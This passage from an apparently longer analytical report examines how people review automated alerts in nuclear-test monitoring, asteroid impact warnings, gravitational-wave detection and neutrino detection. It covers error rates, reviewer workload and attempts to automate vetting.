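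The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, software there looks for signals at each station, then groups signals from different stations that could have come from the same source into candidate events, each with an estimated time, place and size. The software issues three lists, about one, four and six hours after the stations record the data. The second adds more seismic stations and infrasound, which travels slowly, and the third adds late arrivals. Member states receive all three lists, so review delays only the authoritative Reviewed Event Bulletin, issued some days later.

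Analysts examine every candidate on the third list. They discard the false ones, correct the locations of the rest and attach signals that the software overlooked. Sometimes the software has merged two earthquakes into one or split one into two, and analysts have to reassign the signals. They also scan the recordings for events that the software missed. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) describes two further rounds of quality control. An event goes on the analysts' full list if at least three seismic stations recorded it, or two stations for infrasound or ocean sound. The reviewed bulletin requires three of the network's primary stations.

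Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that, from June 1999 to May 2023, the third automatic list contained 1,270,000 candidates, the analysts' full list 945,000 events and the reviewed bulletin 760,000. That is about 145, 108 and 87 a day. A small staff can look at 145 candidates a day one by one, but could not do the same with Rubin's alerts.

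### What analysts reject, correct and add

These totals understate how much the analysts change, because analysts both add and remove events. Wang and colleagues counted 167,966 added events between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day, or 27% of the full list. Matching the two lists differently gave 36%, while *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), the abstract of the same talk, gives about 20%. If the share was 27% to 36% for the whole period since 1999, analysts discarded or merged roughly half of the automatic candidates.

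The first list, released after an hour, is a little worse. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 of the first list's candidates from October 2013 to November 2023 with the analysts' full list and found no match for 58% of them.

Analysts' corrections are harder to count. Seismic waves reach a station by several routes, and the software has to identify the route before it can group signals properly. At three South American stations, Wang and colleagues found that the software applied one common route label to only 69%, 63% and 7% as many signals as the analysts did. Such mistakes can make the software drop a real event. Analysts restored a magnitude 4.4 event near the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations had recorded. The software had put it on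 its first list but dropped it from the second and third.

Most of the events analysts add are smaller, with magnitudes around 3.5. Ali and Alamneh estimate in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that scanning the recordings supplies 17–21% of events, mostly below magnitude 4. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) suggests a larger human contribution, because only about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin started from the third automatic list. The estimates probably differ partly because an event that an analyst rebuilds from misplaced signals can count as either a correction or an addition.

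Whichever figure is right, the analysts find many real events that the software missed. Someone who only scans a telescope's candidates cannot raise recall this way.

### Fewer missed events, almost as many false ones

The centre's standard grouping software dates from the 1990s. A newer program, NET-VISA, uses a statistical model of how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them and how often stations record false signals. It searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA reduced missed events by 60%.

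Since January 2018, analysts have worked through the standard list before looking at NET-VISA's extra candidates. The centre compared both programs' results with the reviewed bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Standard software | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the bulletin that the software found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Candidates that matched an event in the bulletin | 44.1% | 47.5% |

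NET-VISA missed 55% fewer events, close to the earlier claim, which saved the analysts some searching. But more than half of its candidates still had no match in the bulletin, and its list was about 15% longer, so the analysts had slightly more to reject. The comparison favours NET-VISA a little, because analysts had taken some of the bulletin's events from NET-VISA's list.

The developers had decided that missing an event was ten times as bad as listing a false one. By that weighting, a candidate should be listed if its chance of being real is above one in eleven, so the developers should expect many false candidates. NET-VISA also relearns some of its settings every week from the analysts' last 60 days of work, so it may learn to miss the same kinds of events they miss. In 2025 Ali and Alamneh still listed it among the tools for scanning and recommended building it into the automatic stage.

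Cohen and colleagues tried to remove false candidates before the analysts see them, using a clue that the standard software ignores. If an earthquake really happened, the stations near it should have recorded it. Let π be the chance that a given station detects an event of that size at that distance. The probability of the whole pattern is then

(product of π over stations that detected it) × (product of 1 − π over stations that did not).

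If three working stations each had a 90% chance of recording an event and none did, that alone multiplies the probability by 0.001. Analysts already reason this way, and the researchers gave the same information to a simple classifier. With cutoffs set to keep 95% of real events, it rejected 59% of the false candidates, compared with 30% when it had no measure of how well the signals fitted the physics. A random forest, which is a more complex classifier, rejected 72%.

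In the test year, the first list had about 169 candidates a day. If 58% of those were false, the random forest would spare the analysts about 71 false candidates and discard three or four real events each day. Scanning might recover some of those events. The classifier was trained on the analysts' own list of real events, so the test cannot identify real events that both would reject.

### Six tests and two small events

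North Korea's nuclear tests offer a rare chance to check the system against known explosions, because the government announced all of them. According to CTBTO (2026), the network detected all six. The standard software put even the first one, a magnitude 4.1 event in 2006, on its automatic list, using 13 signals. Six detections in six tests are still compatible with a true recall of only 61%, and they don't show how well the system would detect much smaller explosions.

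NET-VISA rates an event as more likely where earthquakes are common, which raises the concern that it could miss a secret test in a place that has none. The location of the 2013 test lowered the event's score by 12.7 points, but the signals were so clear that the total was still 821.5. The same penalty might matter for a weak event that only a few stations recorded.

Analysts don't decide whether an event was a nuclear test. After their review, software checks the events for signs of a natural origin, such as great depth. It also compares P-waves, which compress the rock, with S-waves, which shake it sideways. Explosions usually produce strong P-waves and weaker S-waves, while earthquakes tend to do the opposite. A South Korean station recorded this difference between North Korea's 2006 test and a nearby earthquake in 2002.

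Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that this step screens out 32% of reviewed events as natural or otherwise non-nuclear. Another 35% are too small to consider, 19% have too little data and 14% do not meet the criteria for natural events. About two thirds stay on a list of potentially suspicious events, most of them only because the software could not judge them. The member states then assess the events on this list.

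This division of labour probably protects the analysts from the low-prevalence effect. About half of the candidates they see are real events, so they routinely confirm them. If their job were to spot nuclear explosions, they would have found only six among the 815,005 events in the reviewed bulletins from 2000 to 2024, or about one in 136,000.

This system could not settle a recent dispute because the events involved were too small. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75. China denied it. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports two replies from Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organisation. On 6 February he said that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear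 test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question.

The two statements are compatible. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and both events were far below that level. But someone who read only the first statement could easily have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing.

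Other researchers look for small events by comparing new recordings with those of known events nearby. *International Data Centre* (2012) used this method on the aftershocks of a large earthquake and estimated that about 600 of them were missing from the reviewed bulletin. The estimate extrapolates from one of 16 reference events, and analysts would still have had to confirm the new detections.

The number of analysts also limits how many signals people can check. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) reports that after the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, there were so many candidates and signals that human analysis was impossible. A state that wanted to hide a small test might choose such a moment, when analysts have the longest backlog and the ground is already shaking.

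### How an impact probability reaches the public

An image of an asteroid shows its direction but not its distance, so a few early positions can fit many orbits. Software works out which orbits fit and what share of them hit the Earth. Astronomers use the term "virtual impactor" for an orbit that fits the data and ends in a collision.

The calculated probability often rises before it falls to zero. Suppose that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a thin strip of length L, and that the Earth covers a length d of it. If all positions along the strip are equally likely, the chance of an impact is about

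p = d/L.

When the strip of the asteroid's possible positions is 100 times as long as the Earth's diameter, the chance of impact is 1%. New observations shorten the strip, and if it shrinks to 32 times the Earth's diameter with the Earth still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer touches the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. Astronomers should therefore expect the probability to rise for a while even when the asteroid is going to miss.

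NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italy-based service NEODyS make these calculations. Most results go straight to public lists of possible impacts, but the three centres compare results before the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a formal warning.

The network's threshold for a warning is a 1% chance of impact. According to IFLScience's *Global Planetary Defense Protocols Now Active Following Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Discovery*, the warning network and a second group, which plans space missions, both get involved when an asteroid is likely to be larger than 50 metres and has a greater than 1% chance of impact within 50 years.

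### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first asteroid to trigger such a warning was 2024 YR4, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. ATLAS, an automated survey, detected it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. By 29 January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 was above 1%, and ESA (2025) estimated its width at 40 to 100 metres. The Watchers' *Soccer field-sized asteroid 2024 YR4 has 1 in 83 chance* (2025) reported a rating of 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do.

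| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | First formal warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 21 February | below 1% | Network waits to confirm the drop |
| 23 February | 0.004% | Last observations before the final notice |

IAWN sent *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) to the United Nations space office and the mission-planning group. It described a long corridor of possible impact sites that included northern South America and Africa. The network's steering committee then agreed on conditions for writing again that included the chance of impact rising above 10% or falling below 1% (IAWN, *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*). On 24 February, IAWN (2025) issued its final notice, which put the chance at 1 in 26,000.

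That left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Astronomers expected to lose sight of it until 2028, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how a team found two brief opportunities for the James Webb Space Telescope to observe it in February 2026. These observations reduced the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that it will pass 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre, so astronomers have now ruled out both collisions for 2032.

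One miss cannot show whether 3.1% was accurate or too high, because about 97 of every 100 asteroids with that impact probability will miss if the calculations are sound. The three centres' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had not all used the same observations. Comparing their results can expose a mistake in one centre's software, but a bad measurement would affect all three.

The review cost very little here. The warning came 33 days after the first detection, and the possible impact was nearly eight years away.

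### The night of 13 January 2004

There was no time for such a delay with AL00667. Morrison (2004), in *NEO News (02/19/04) Short warning times (and how to deal with them)*, reprints accounts by Clark Chapman and Brian Marsden, two astronomers who were involved. Chang (2004), in *Scientists ponder asteroid scare guidelines*, adds interviews with others. All times below are US Eastern.

At 5:15 p.m. the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, received a routine batch of data from LINEAR, an automated survey in New Mexico. One new object, AL00667, appeared in four images taken over about an hour. Timothy Spahr, an astronomer at the centre, ran the usual software and posted AL00667 and four other objects on a public web page where observers look for new asteroids to confirm. Birtwhistle (2026), in *2004 AS1 (When initial predictions go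 wrong...)*, gives the posting time as 5:50 p.m. Spahr then went out to dinner, not having noticed that, according to the posted orbit, AL00667 would hit the Earth in 27 hours.

Less than an hour later Reiner Stoss, an amateur astronomer in Germany, saw that the page listed a predicted 40-fold increase in brightness by the next day. The asteroid would have to come about six times closer for that to happen. He mentioned the prediction on an internet mailing list. Alan Harris, a professional astronomer following the discussion, worked out that the orbit ended in a collision and emailed several colleagues at 7:09 p.m.

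JPL's specialists tried to reach Spahr, who was still at dinner. At about 8:30 p.m. they found Marsden, the centre's director, working late. The centre normally kept positions from a single night private, but Marsden sent them the four measurements, and shortly before 9 p.m. they could start their own calculations. Steven Chesley of JPL put the chance of an impact at between 10% and 40%.

Marsden, meanwhile, had no new data but replaced the orbit on the web page with another that fitted the same four positions but led away from the Earth. Spahr got home at 10:30, learned what had happened and hurried back to the office, where he posted a third orbit, a near miss, also without new data.

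Only another observation could settle the question, but cloud covered much of Europe and North America. The specialists calculated where the asteroid would be if it were going to hit. At 3:30 a.m. Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado with a 20-inch telescope, searched that area and found nothing, which ruled out the collision. Universe Today's *The Asteroid That Almost Hit* notes that his search covered the whole area, unlike an earlier attempt by another observer.

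LINEAR recorded the asteroid again about 24 hours after the first images. It was much farther away than the first orbit implied, so it had to be much larger, about 500 metres wide instead of 30. It never came within 11 million kilometres of the Earth. Birtwhistle reports that the first of the four positions was wrong by about 3% of the distance the asteroid had moved in that hour.

A person had checked the data before they went on the web page, but only to choose objects for other observers to look at. Nobody treated the page as a public announcement, so nobody checked whether it contained a prediction of disaster. The centre has since changed its software to warn staff about any orbit that crosses the Earth's path.

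### Whether to warn before the sky clears

Chapman told Chang he would not have stayed silent through the next morning. Donald Yeomans, who headed NASA's asteroid office, wanted a second set of observations first. Marsden thought an alarm based on four positions was unreasonable. He expected an answer within another hour or two, according to BBC News' *Earth almost put on impact alert*.

They weighed the same probability differently. Under the earlier rule for announcements, Chapman's position makes sense at a one-in-four chance if the harm from a false alarm is less than a third of the benefit from a true warning.

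But even a correct warning might not have helped much that night. Nobody knew where the asteroid would land, so officials would not have known whom to evacuate. An object 30 metres wide might also have exploded too high to do much damage. Waiting for Warner's search took about ten of the 27 hours and gave a definite answer in place of a very uncertain probability. Chapman's argument would have been stronger if the clouds had stayed until morning.

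The probability was also doubtful. The International Astronomical Union's working group on near-Earth objects, which Morrison chaired, pointed out that many asteroids look like impactors after a single night and that the great majority are false alarms. Real impactors found days before they hit are extremely rare by comparison. A calculation based only on which orbits fit four positions leaves out this base rate, so it can give far too high a probability.

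### The 1998 announcement and the rules that followed

Six years earlier, in March 1998, Marsden himself had announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028 and that a collision was unlikely but possible. The announcement frightened people around the world. By the next day astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and the improved orbit put its closest approach at about 960,000 kilometres, well beyond the Moon. Other specialists then showed that the observations available before the announcement were enough to rule out a collision.

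The International Astronomical Union later offered astronomers an optional peer review of impact calculations before release. For 1997 XF11, a second specialist with the same data could have caught the mistake, and a few days' delay would have made no difference to a threat 30 years away. Review would not have helped with AL00667, because specialists at JPL did check that prediction and agreed that the four positions allowed an impact. The working group acknowledged that its review procedure did not apply to impacts predicted within days.

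It therefore suggested two interim rules in February 2004. Observatories should release the raw data at once whenever any possible orbit leads to an early impact, so specialists everywhere can check one another's work. Observers should also search first for the virtual impactor, even if they lose track of the real asteroid for a few days. The first rule addressed a failure on the night itself, when specialists in Arizona and Italy never received the four positions.

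### Corrections that leave no trace

The treaty organisation keeps its automatic lists and lets member states see them, so outsiders can count how often its analysts reject candidates. They can't count how often the analysts are wrong, because there is often no independent record to check against. Seismologists can sometimes confirm an event through local stations or mining companies, but a small event in an empty region may not appear in any other record. A blind second review of some rejected candidates would help estimate the error rate, as would adding simulated explosions to the recordings.

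The record of asteroid warnings contains even less information about the reviewers. When the centres find a mistake while comparing their results, they issue no warning, so the list of formal warnings doesn't show the mistakes they caught. If they held back a true warning for too long, the list would show its release date but not how many hours earlier the software had found the danger.

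## Gravitational-wave and neutrino alerts: people check after release

When two black holes or neutron stars spiral together and merge, they send out gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly change the distance between a detector's mirrors. In the run that ended in August 2017, scientists at LIGO and Virgo checked each candidate signal before they alerted astronomers elsewhere. *Public Alerts* (2019), a set of slides for astronomers from the LIGO-Virgo Low-latency Analysis Group, announced that nobody would vet the first alert in the next run. People now review a candidate while telescopes are already turning towards it, and retract the alert if they reject it.

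### From merger to verdict

Several independent searches examine the data as they arrive. Most compare them with predicted signals, while others look for any burst of power that appears in more than one detector. Each search gives its candidate a false-alarm rate, an estimate of how often noise alone would produce something as convincing. Software then groups candidates that fall within a second of one another, picks the best, estimates where in the sky the signal came from, and sends an alert. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 30.4 seconds from the merger to this first alert in the latest run, from May 2023 to November 2025.

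A second automatic alert follows after about five minutes, when the slower searches have returned results. The Rapid Response Team, scientists on duty around the clock, then confirms the candidate or retracts the alert (Arnaud, Driggers and colleagues, 2026, *The LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Observing Run 4*).

The team works from a data quality report that software compiles within minutes. The report shows whether each detector was running normally, whether its noise was steady, and whether any of the thousands of other sensors at the sites, such as accelerometers and magnetometers, picked up a disturbance at the same moment. Some of these sensors respond to movements of the mirrors, so a real gravitational wave could show up in them and look like local interference. To identify these sensors, staff push the mirrors with laser light in known patterns and check about 5,000 channels for a response, as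 Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) explain in *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth*.

On 8 July 2023, a search flagged what looked like a merger of two black holes with a total mass of at least 50 Suns. An image classifier described in *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) gave the same data a 97.8% probability of being a "blip", a common kind of glitch. The team retracted the alert about 40 minutes after the first detection.

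The official guide, LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, allows the team up to 24 hours to reach a verdict, but the team is usually much faster. *Low Latency Alerts Update* (De Pietri, Ghosh and Morisaki, 2023) reported that most verdicts came within an hour, and by July 2025 Arnaud and colleagues put the average at a few tens of minutes at most. In the previous run, from April 2019 to March 2020, the quickest verdicts took about 20 minutes, and a few took an hour or more.

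### Alerts that nobody reviews

The team reviews only alerts that the collaboration classes as significant. A merger candidate qualifies if one search gives it a false-alarm rate of at most one every six months. For bursts of unknown shape, the limit is one every three years. Because several searches run at once, the collaboration expects about one false significant alert a month from the merger searches and one a year from the burst searches. A low-significance alert needs only a false-alarm rate below two a day in a single search, and up to 14 of them a day may be false.

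*GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports that the searches sent out alerts for 1,820 candidates in the second part of the run, from April 2024 to January 2025. Only 114 were significant, and the other 94% stayed public without a human decision on them.

This deferral rule sends people the most convincing candidates instead of the borderline ones. That suits astronomers, who are most likely to use telescope time on the convincing ones. It also means most of the candidates reviewers see are real, since De Pietri and colleagues say the threshold aims at a purity above 90%. The laboratory experiments suggest that when most candidates are real, people accept too many false ones and seldom reject real ones.

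The candidate S250818k, from 18 August 2025, fell just below the threshold for significance, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 5.6 months. Astronomers followed up a source of light that might have come from the same event, and the collaboration published mass estimates that it normally reserves for significant candidates. If the signal was real, it probably involved an object lighter than the Sun yet denser than a white dwarf, which no standard theory of stars can explain. Nobody has confirmed a merger involving such an object. The guide lets the collaboration promote a low-significance candidate when other evidence supports it, but someone has to find that evidence first.

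A second candidate of the same kind, S251112cm, followed in November, with a false-alarm rate of about one per six years. It was significant and went to the team, but telescopes found no convincing source of light.

### Two hundred shifts for each retraction

The Rapid Response Team has three levels. Two level-0 members, who need not be specialists, are always online to vet new candidates. They can call level-1 experts, who each know one part of the system well. For a complex problem or a major decision, the team convenes a larger level-2 meeting at short notice. The collaboration divides the level-0 shifts among Europe and Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas, so members can work in daylight.

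By July 2025, more than 600 people had worked over 4,000 level-0 shifts, with help from more than 50 experts, 13 representatives of the detector sites and four shift managers. They had confirmed just over 200 alerts and retracted about 20, which is around 18 shifts for each alert they confirmed or retracted, and around 200 for each retraction.

The review team spends nearly all of the hours it covers waiting for alerts. De Pietri and colleagues expected about three significant alerts a week, so at half an hour each, reviewing takes up less than 1% of those hours. A candidate therefore hardly ever waits behind another one, as it would with a busy reviewer, but this speed depends on having reviewers who are idle most of the time.

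Sources differ on whether a person looks at every significant alert straight away. *GWTC-5.0* and the official guide say that people vet all of them, and Sainrat (2023), in *Status of O4 alerts*, calls the vetting systematic. Glanzer and colleagues write that candidates with no flag in the data quality report need no further human review in the first minutes, though someone examines every candidate later. Both accounts could be right if Glanzer and colleagues are describing only the check for noise and the team still has to approve the alert.

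### Why retractions became rarer

| Period | Significant alerts | Retracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to March 2020 | 79 | about 23 | 29% |
| May 2023 to January 2024 | 93 | 11 | 12% |
| April 2024 to January 2025 | 114 | 9 | 8% |

In the first row, the count of 79 candidates that people vetted in that run comes from *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events with the Data Quality Report* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), and the count of 56 that survived comes from Sainrat. The second row comes from *GWTC-4.0* (2025) and the third from *GWTC-5.0*.

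Seven of the 20 retractions in the later run came from early-warning searches, which look for neutron stars in the last seconds before they merge. If the merger does not then appear in the full data, the alert must have been false, so these retractions require little judgment. Without them, the rates in the last two rows are about 8% and 5%.

Better software explains at least some of the improvement. *The MBTA Pipeline for Detecting Compact Binary Coalescences in the Fourth LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA* (2025) credits improved handling of glitches. Another search pipeline now automatically discards any candidate within a second of a time when the auxiliary sensors clearly indicate a glitch. These candidates never reach the reviewers, so the retraction count cannot show whether any were real.

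A very low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that a candidate is real. De Pietri and colleagues list a retracted candidate, S230712a, with a reported rate of less than one in nine million years. Searches calculate these rates from earlier data, on the assumption that the noise has not changed. A new detector fault can make that assumption false, and the software can then rate a glitch as almost certainly real.

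The number of searches that find a candidate may be a better guide. In the first four months of the run, reviewers retracted one of the 40 significant alerts that came from several searches, but five of the 11 that came from a single search. They based their decisions on detector noise, not the number of searches. Reviewing only the 11 would have caught five of the six false alerts with about a fifth of the work. With so few retractions, the true difference could be much smaller.

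### What later analysis says about the reviewers

Months after each part of the run, the collaboration searches the data again with better measurements of the noise. *GWTC-4.0* compares the results with the first part's 93 significant alerts. Reviewers had retracted 11 of these, and none of the 11 reappeared, even at the loose limit of two false alarms a day. Of the 82 that reviewers had let stand, five did not meet a stricter limit of one false alarm a year.

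Leaving out the early-warning alerts, reviewers therefore rejected seven of the 12 candidates that the later search did not support, and none of the 77 that it did. In the terms of the earlier model, s is close to 100% and r is at least 58%, or higher if any of the five unsupported candidates they kept were weak but real. Keeping all 77 supported candidates is still compatible with a long-run rate of wrongly rejecting about 4% of real events. The two searches also use the same detectors, so a glitch that looks like a signal in both would count as a real event here.

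By this measure, review raised the purity of the significant alerts from 87% to 94%. That is a modest gain for so many shifts, but reviewers do more than retract alerts. In the second part of the run, 25 of the alerts they let stand had glitches that analysts had to subtract from the data to measure the source properly.

Recall depends far more on the software. The Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run* (2025) reports 128 mergers from the first part of the run after full analysis, about 50% more than were found in real time. If the 77 supported alerts are all among them, about two in five real mergers never reached the team as significant alerts.

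A confirmed alert can still misidentify its source. Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues added thousands of artificial signals to a week of old data and ran the whole alert system on it. Among mergers that passed the public threshold, software gave the correct source type a probability above 50% for 98% of black-hole mergers, but for only about 35% of mergers of two neutron stars, which are the most likely to produce light. The mix of artificial signals differed from the real population, which may have distorted these probabilities. Two searches also mistook a few artificial bursts, including simulated supernovae, for black-hole mergers, with a probability above 96% each time.

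### What a delay would have cost in 2017

The neutron-star merger of 17 August 2017 is still the best example of what astronomers could lose. Its gravitational waves arrived at 12:41 Universal Time. Less than two seconds later, NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays, and the satellite's software sent a notice within seconds.

| Time after the merger | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Fermi detects gamma rays |
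| 6 minutes | LIGO software flags the signal in one detector |
| 27 minutes | First gravitational-wave notice to astronomers |
| about 5 hours | First sky map from all three detectors |
| about 11 hours | A telescope in Chile finds the glow |

The software flagged the signal only at LIGO's detector in Hanford, Washington. At the other LIGO detector, in Livingston, Louisiana, a loud glitch occurred about a second before the merger, and the automatic search did not report a match. Scientists who looked at the Livingston data could see the signal running through the glitch. They had to remove the glitch before they could combine the data with those from Hanford and Virgo and narrow the source's location to about 30 square degrees of sky, roughly 150 times the area of the full Moon.

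A person saved this candidate after a software error, which is the reverse of what reviewers usually do for an alert. The map's delay did less harm than it might have because telescopes in Chile had to wait for nightfall anyway.

Such an overlap is less of a coincidence than it seems. If glitches occur at random at a rate g per second in each of n detectors, the chance that at least one falls within a window of t seconds is

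1 − e^(−ngt).

Davis and colleagues give a typical rate of one glitch, or short burst of noise, per minute in each detector during the 2019–2020 run. At that rate, the chance of at least one glitch in an eight-second window is about 12% for one detector and about a third for three. The chance is higher for a neutron-star signal, which lasts much longer than eight seconds.

The glow was brightest after one or two days and then faded by about one magnitude a day, keeping only 40% of its brightness each day. At that rate, a half-hour review loses about 2% of the remaining light, and a five-hour delay about 17%. A review before the alert would therefore do little harm to observations made after the peak. It would do more harm in the first hours, when the light is still rising and changing colour, because later observations cannot replace the ones missed.

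Davis and colleagues argue that most of the benefit of vetting comes between five minutes and one day. Many telescopes react faster than that, but they spend little time on each target, so a false alert wastes little of it. Large surveys need about an hour to start, so a retraction after 40 minutes can reach them before they begin observing.

### Seventy-nine old candidates and an automatic reviewer

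Davis and colleagues also tested how much of the vetting they could automate. Their toolkit, DQRbuild, runs tests on the data around a candidate and raises a flag if any test finds a problem. Some tests look for excess power near the signal or compare its image with known kinds of glitch. Others check whether an auxiliary sensor was disturbed at the same time.

The researchers ran the toolkit on all 79 candidates that people had vetted in 2019 and 2020, including those later retracted. With three detectors, that makes 237 cases, but the detector was not observing in 33 of them, which leaves 204. People had found a problem in 52 of those.

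| | Toolkit raised a flag | Toolkit raised no flag |
|---|---|---|
| People found a problem | 50 | 2 |
| People found no problem | 37 | 115 |

The toolkit found 96% of the problems and raised false alarms in 24% of the clean cases. Combining tests makes false alarms hard to avoid. Each test's threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean data, and seven independent tests would together flag 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. One test, which looks for excess power, found 83% of the problems by itself. The image classifier found only 37% but never raised a false alarm. A third test, which looks for matching disturbances in the auxiliary sensors, flagged clean cases more often than faulty ones, and the researchers dropped it from the rest of the analysis.

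Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but the toolkit would also miss more problems. When the researchers cut the false-alarm rate to 10%, the toolkit found fewer than 75% of the problems.

They then considered what would have happened if people had looked only at flagged candidates. The software would have cleared 24% of the 79 by itself, and people would have overturned 45% of the remaining flags. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of candidates.

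| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| No flag, no person needed | 19 |
| Flagged, but a person finds no problem | 27 |
| Flagged, and a person agrees | 33 |

The toolkit flagged every candidate with a problem, although it missed two problems when the researchers counted each detector separately. Both results are possible because a flag at any one detector sends the whole candidate to a person.

A saving of 24% is small, and it would not shrink the Rapid Response Team by a quarter, because someone has to be on duty in case a flag appears and team members spend most of their shifts waiting.

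The toolkit also cannot interpret a flag. A glitch near a real signal calls for a warning or a corrected sky map, while a glitch that looks like a signal calls for a retraction. About a quarter of the published events from that run had some problem with the data, so software that retracted every flagged candidate would have withdrawn many real mergers. Davis and colleagues therefore see automating the decisions, as opposed to the tests, as work still to do. They also note that software would need to allow for signals of an unexpected shape, which a reviewer might recognise as new.

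Speed may be the greater benefit for now. In November 2019, a candidate called S191110af matched excess noise from a small device that controls LIGO Hanford's optics. Investigators took several days to find this link, which led to the retraction. The toolkit found it within five minutes of receiving the data it needed. In the run that began in 2023, staff used the toolkit alongside human reviewers. For the run's second and third parts, they gave each test its own threshold. Glanzer and colleagues report that this change caught more real problems with fewer spurious flags, but they give no figures.

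### When experts disagree about a glitch

The 52 problems in the test come from a second review rather than from the reports made at the time. Davis and colleagues rechecked all 79 candidates by hand because the original reviewers had applied different standards of what counted as a problem. The notices for S190718y, from July 2019, listed no data problems, but the second review found problems at both LIGO detectors.

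Reviewing everything again gave the test a consistent standard, but that standard came from the people who built the toolkit. If they look for the same features as their software, they will agree with it more often than an outsider would. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that other experts would probably sort some of the candidates differently.

It is hard to say how differently the software and analysts judge glitches. *Identifying glitches near gravitational-wave signals from compact binary coalescences using the Q-transform* (Vazsonyi and Davis, 2022) compared an early version of the excess-power test with the glitches that analysts had removed for the published catalogues. The two differed in 28 of 236 cases. The software flagged 24 glitches that were not on the catalogues' list and missed four that were. Agreement was 99% for Hanford, 87% for Livingston and 75% for Virgo.

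Vazsonyi and Davis name differences between people as one possible cause, but they did not have two experts judge the same data independently. Many of the extra glitches were brief and at high frequencies, so the analysts may have noticed them and judged them harmless. In that case nobody made a mistake, because the software only checked whether a glitch was present, while the analysts were deciding whether it mattered.

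As with the Sloan labels, a program's score against experts' verdicts partly measures its agreement with those experts. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree on only 82% of cases. A program that scores 96% against one of them agrees with that expert more often than the other expert does, perhaps because it has learned that expert's habits. Two blind reviews of the same 79 candidates would show how much the experts differ. Testing with planted glitches and signals would avoid the problem because the correct answers are known.

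### Neutrino alerts

When a massive star's core collapses, it releases a huge number of neutrinos, particles that pass through the rest of the star almost unhindered. The light emerges only when the shock wave reaches the surface, minutes to about a day later, depending on the star's size. Astronomers can therefore use a neutrino alert to prepare for a supernova before anyone can see it. Supernovae close enough for their neutrinos to be detected occur only a few times a century, and the last was in 1987.

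The Supernova Early Warning System, a network that links neutrino detectors around the world, was designed to send such an alert with no human check. Its founders wanted the alert to be prompt and to be false less than once a century. They achieved this by requiring at least two detectors to report a burst within 10 seconds of each other. If each of N detectors raises a false alarm at random at a rate f, the rate of false coincidences within τ seconds is

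N(N − 1)f²τ.

If four detectors each raise one false alarm a week, requiring alarms from two detectors leads to about one false alert in 97 years. This check replaces human review before release and takes only seconds. The estimate assumes that the false alarms are independent. A software fault or timing error that affected several detectors at once could produce a false alert much sooner.

Super-Kamiokande, a tank holding 50,000 tonnes of water under a mountain in Japan, can also estimate the direction of a supernova from its own data. Its scientists originally planned to meet to confirm a burst before announcing it, within about an hour. Since December 2021, software has sent the notice automatically when the burst is clear enough. An hour's delay would do little harm if the star were large, because its light would take many hours to emerge, but the first light from a compact star could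 be over within that hour.

IceCube, a detector in the ice at the South Pole, looks for single high-energy neutrinos from distant galaxies. Its software sends an alert in under a minute. Scientists then run slower calculations and usually publish a more accurate estimate of the neutrino's direction within hours. For a neutrino detected on 22 September 2017, the first notice went out after 43 seconds and the refined position about four hours later. Telescopes found a flaring galaxy at that position, and it became the first strong candidate for the source of such a neutrino.

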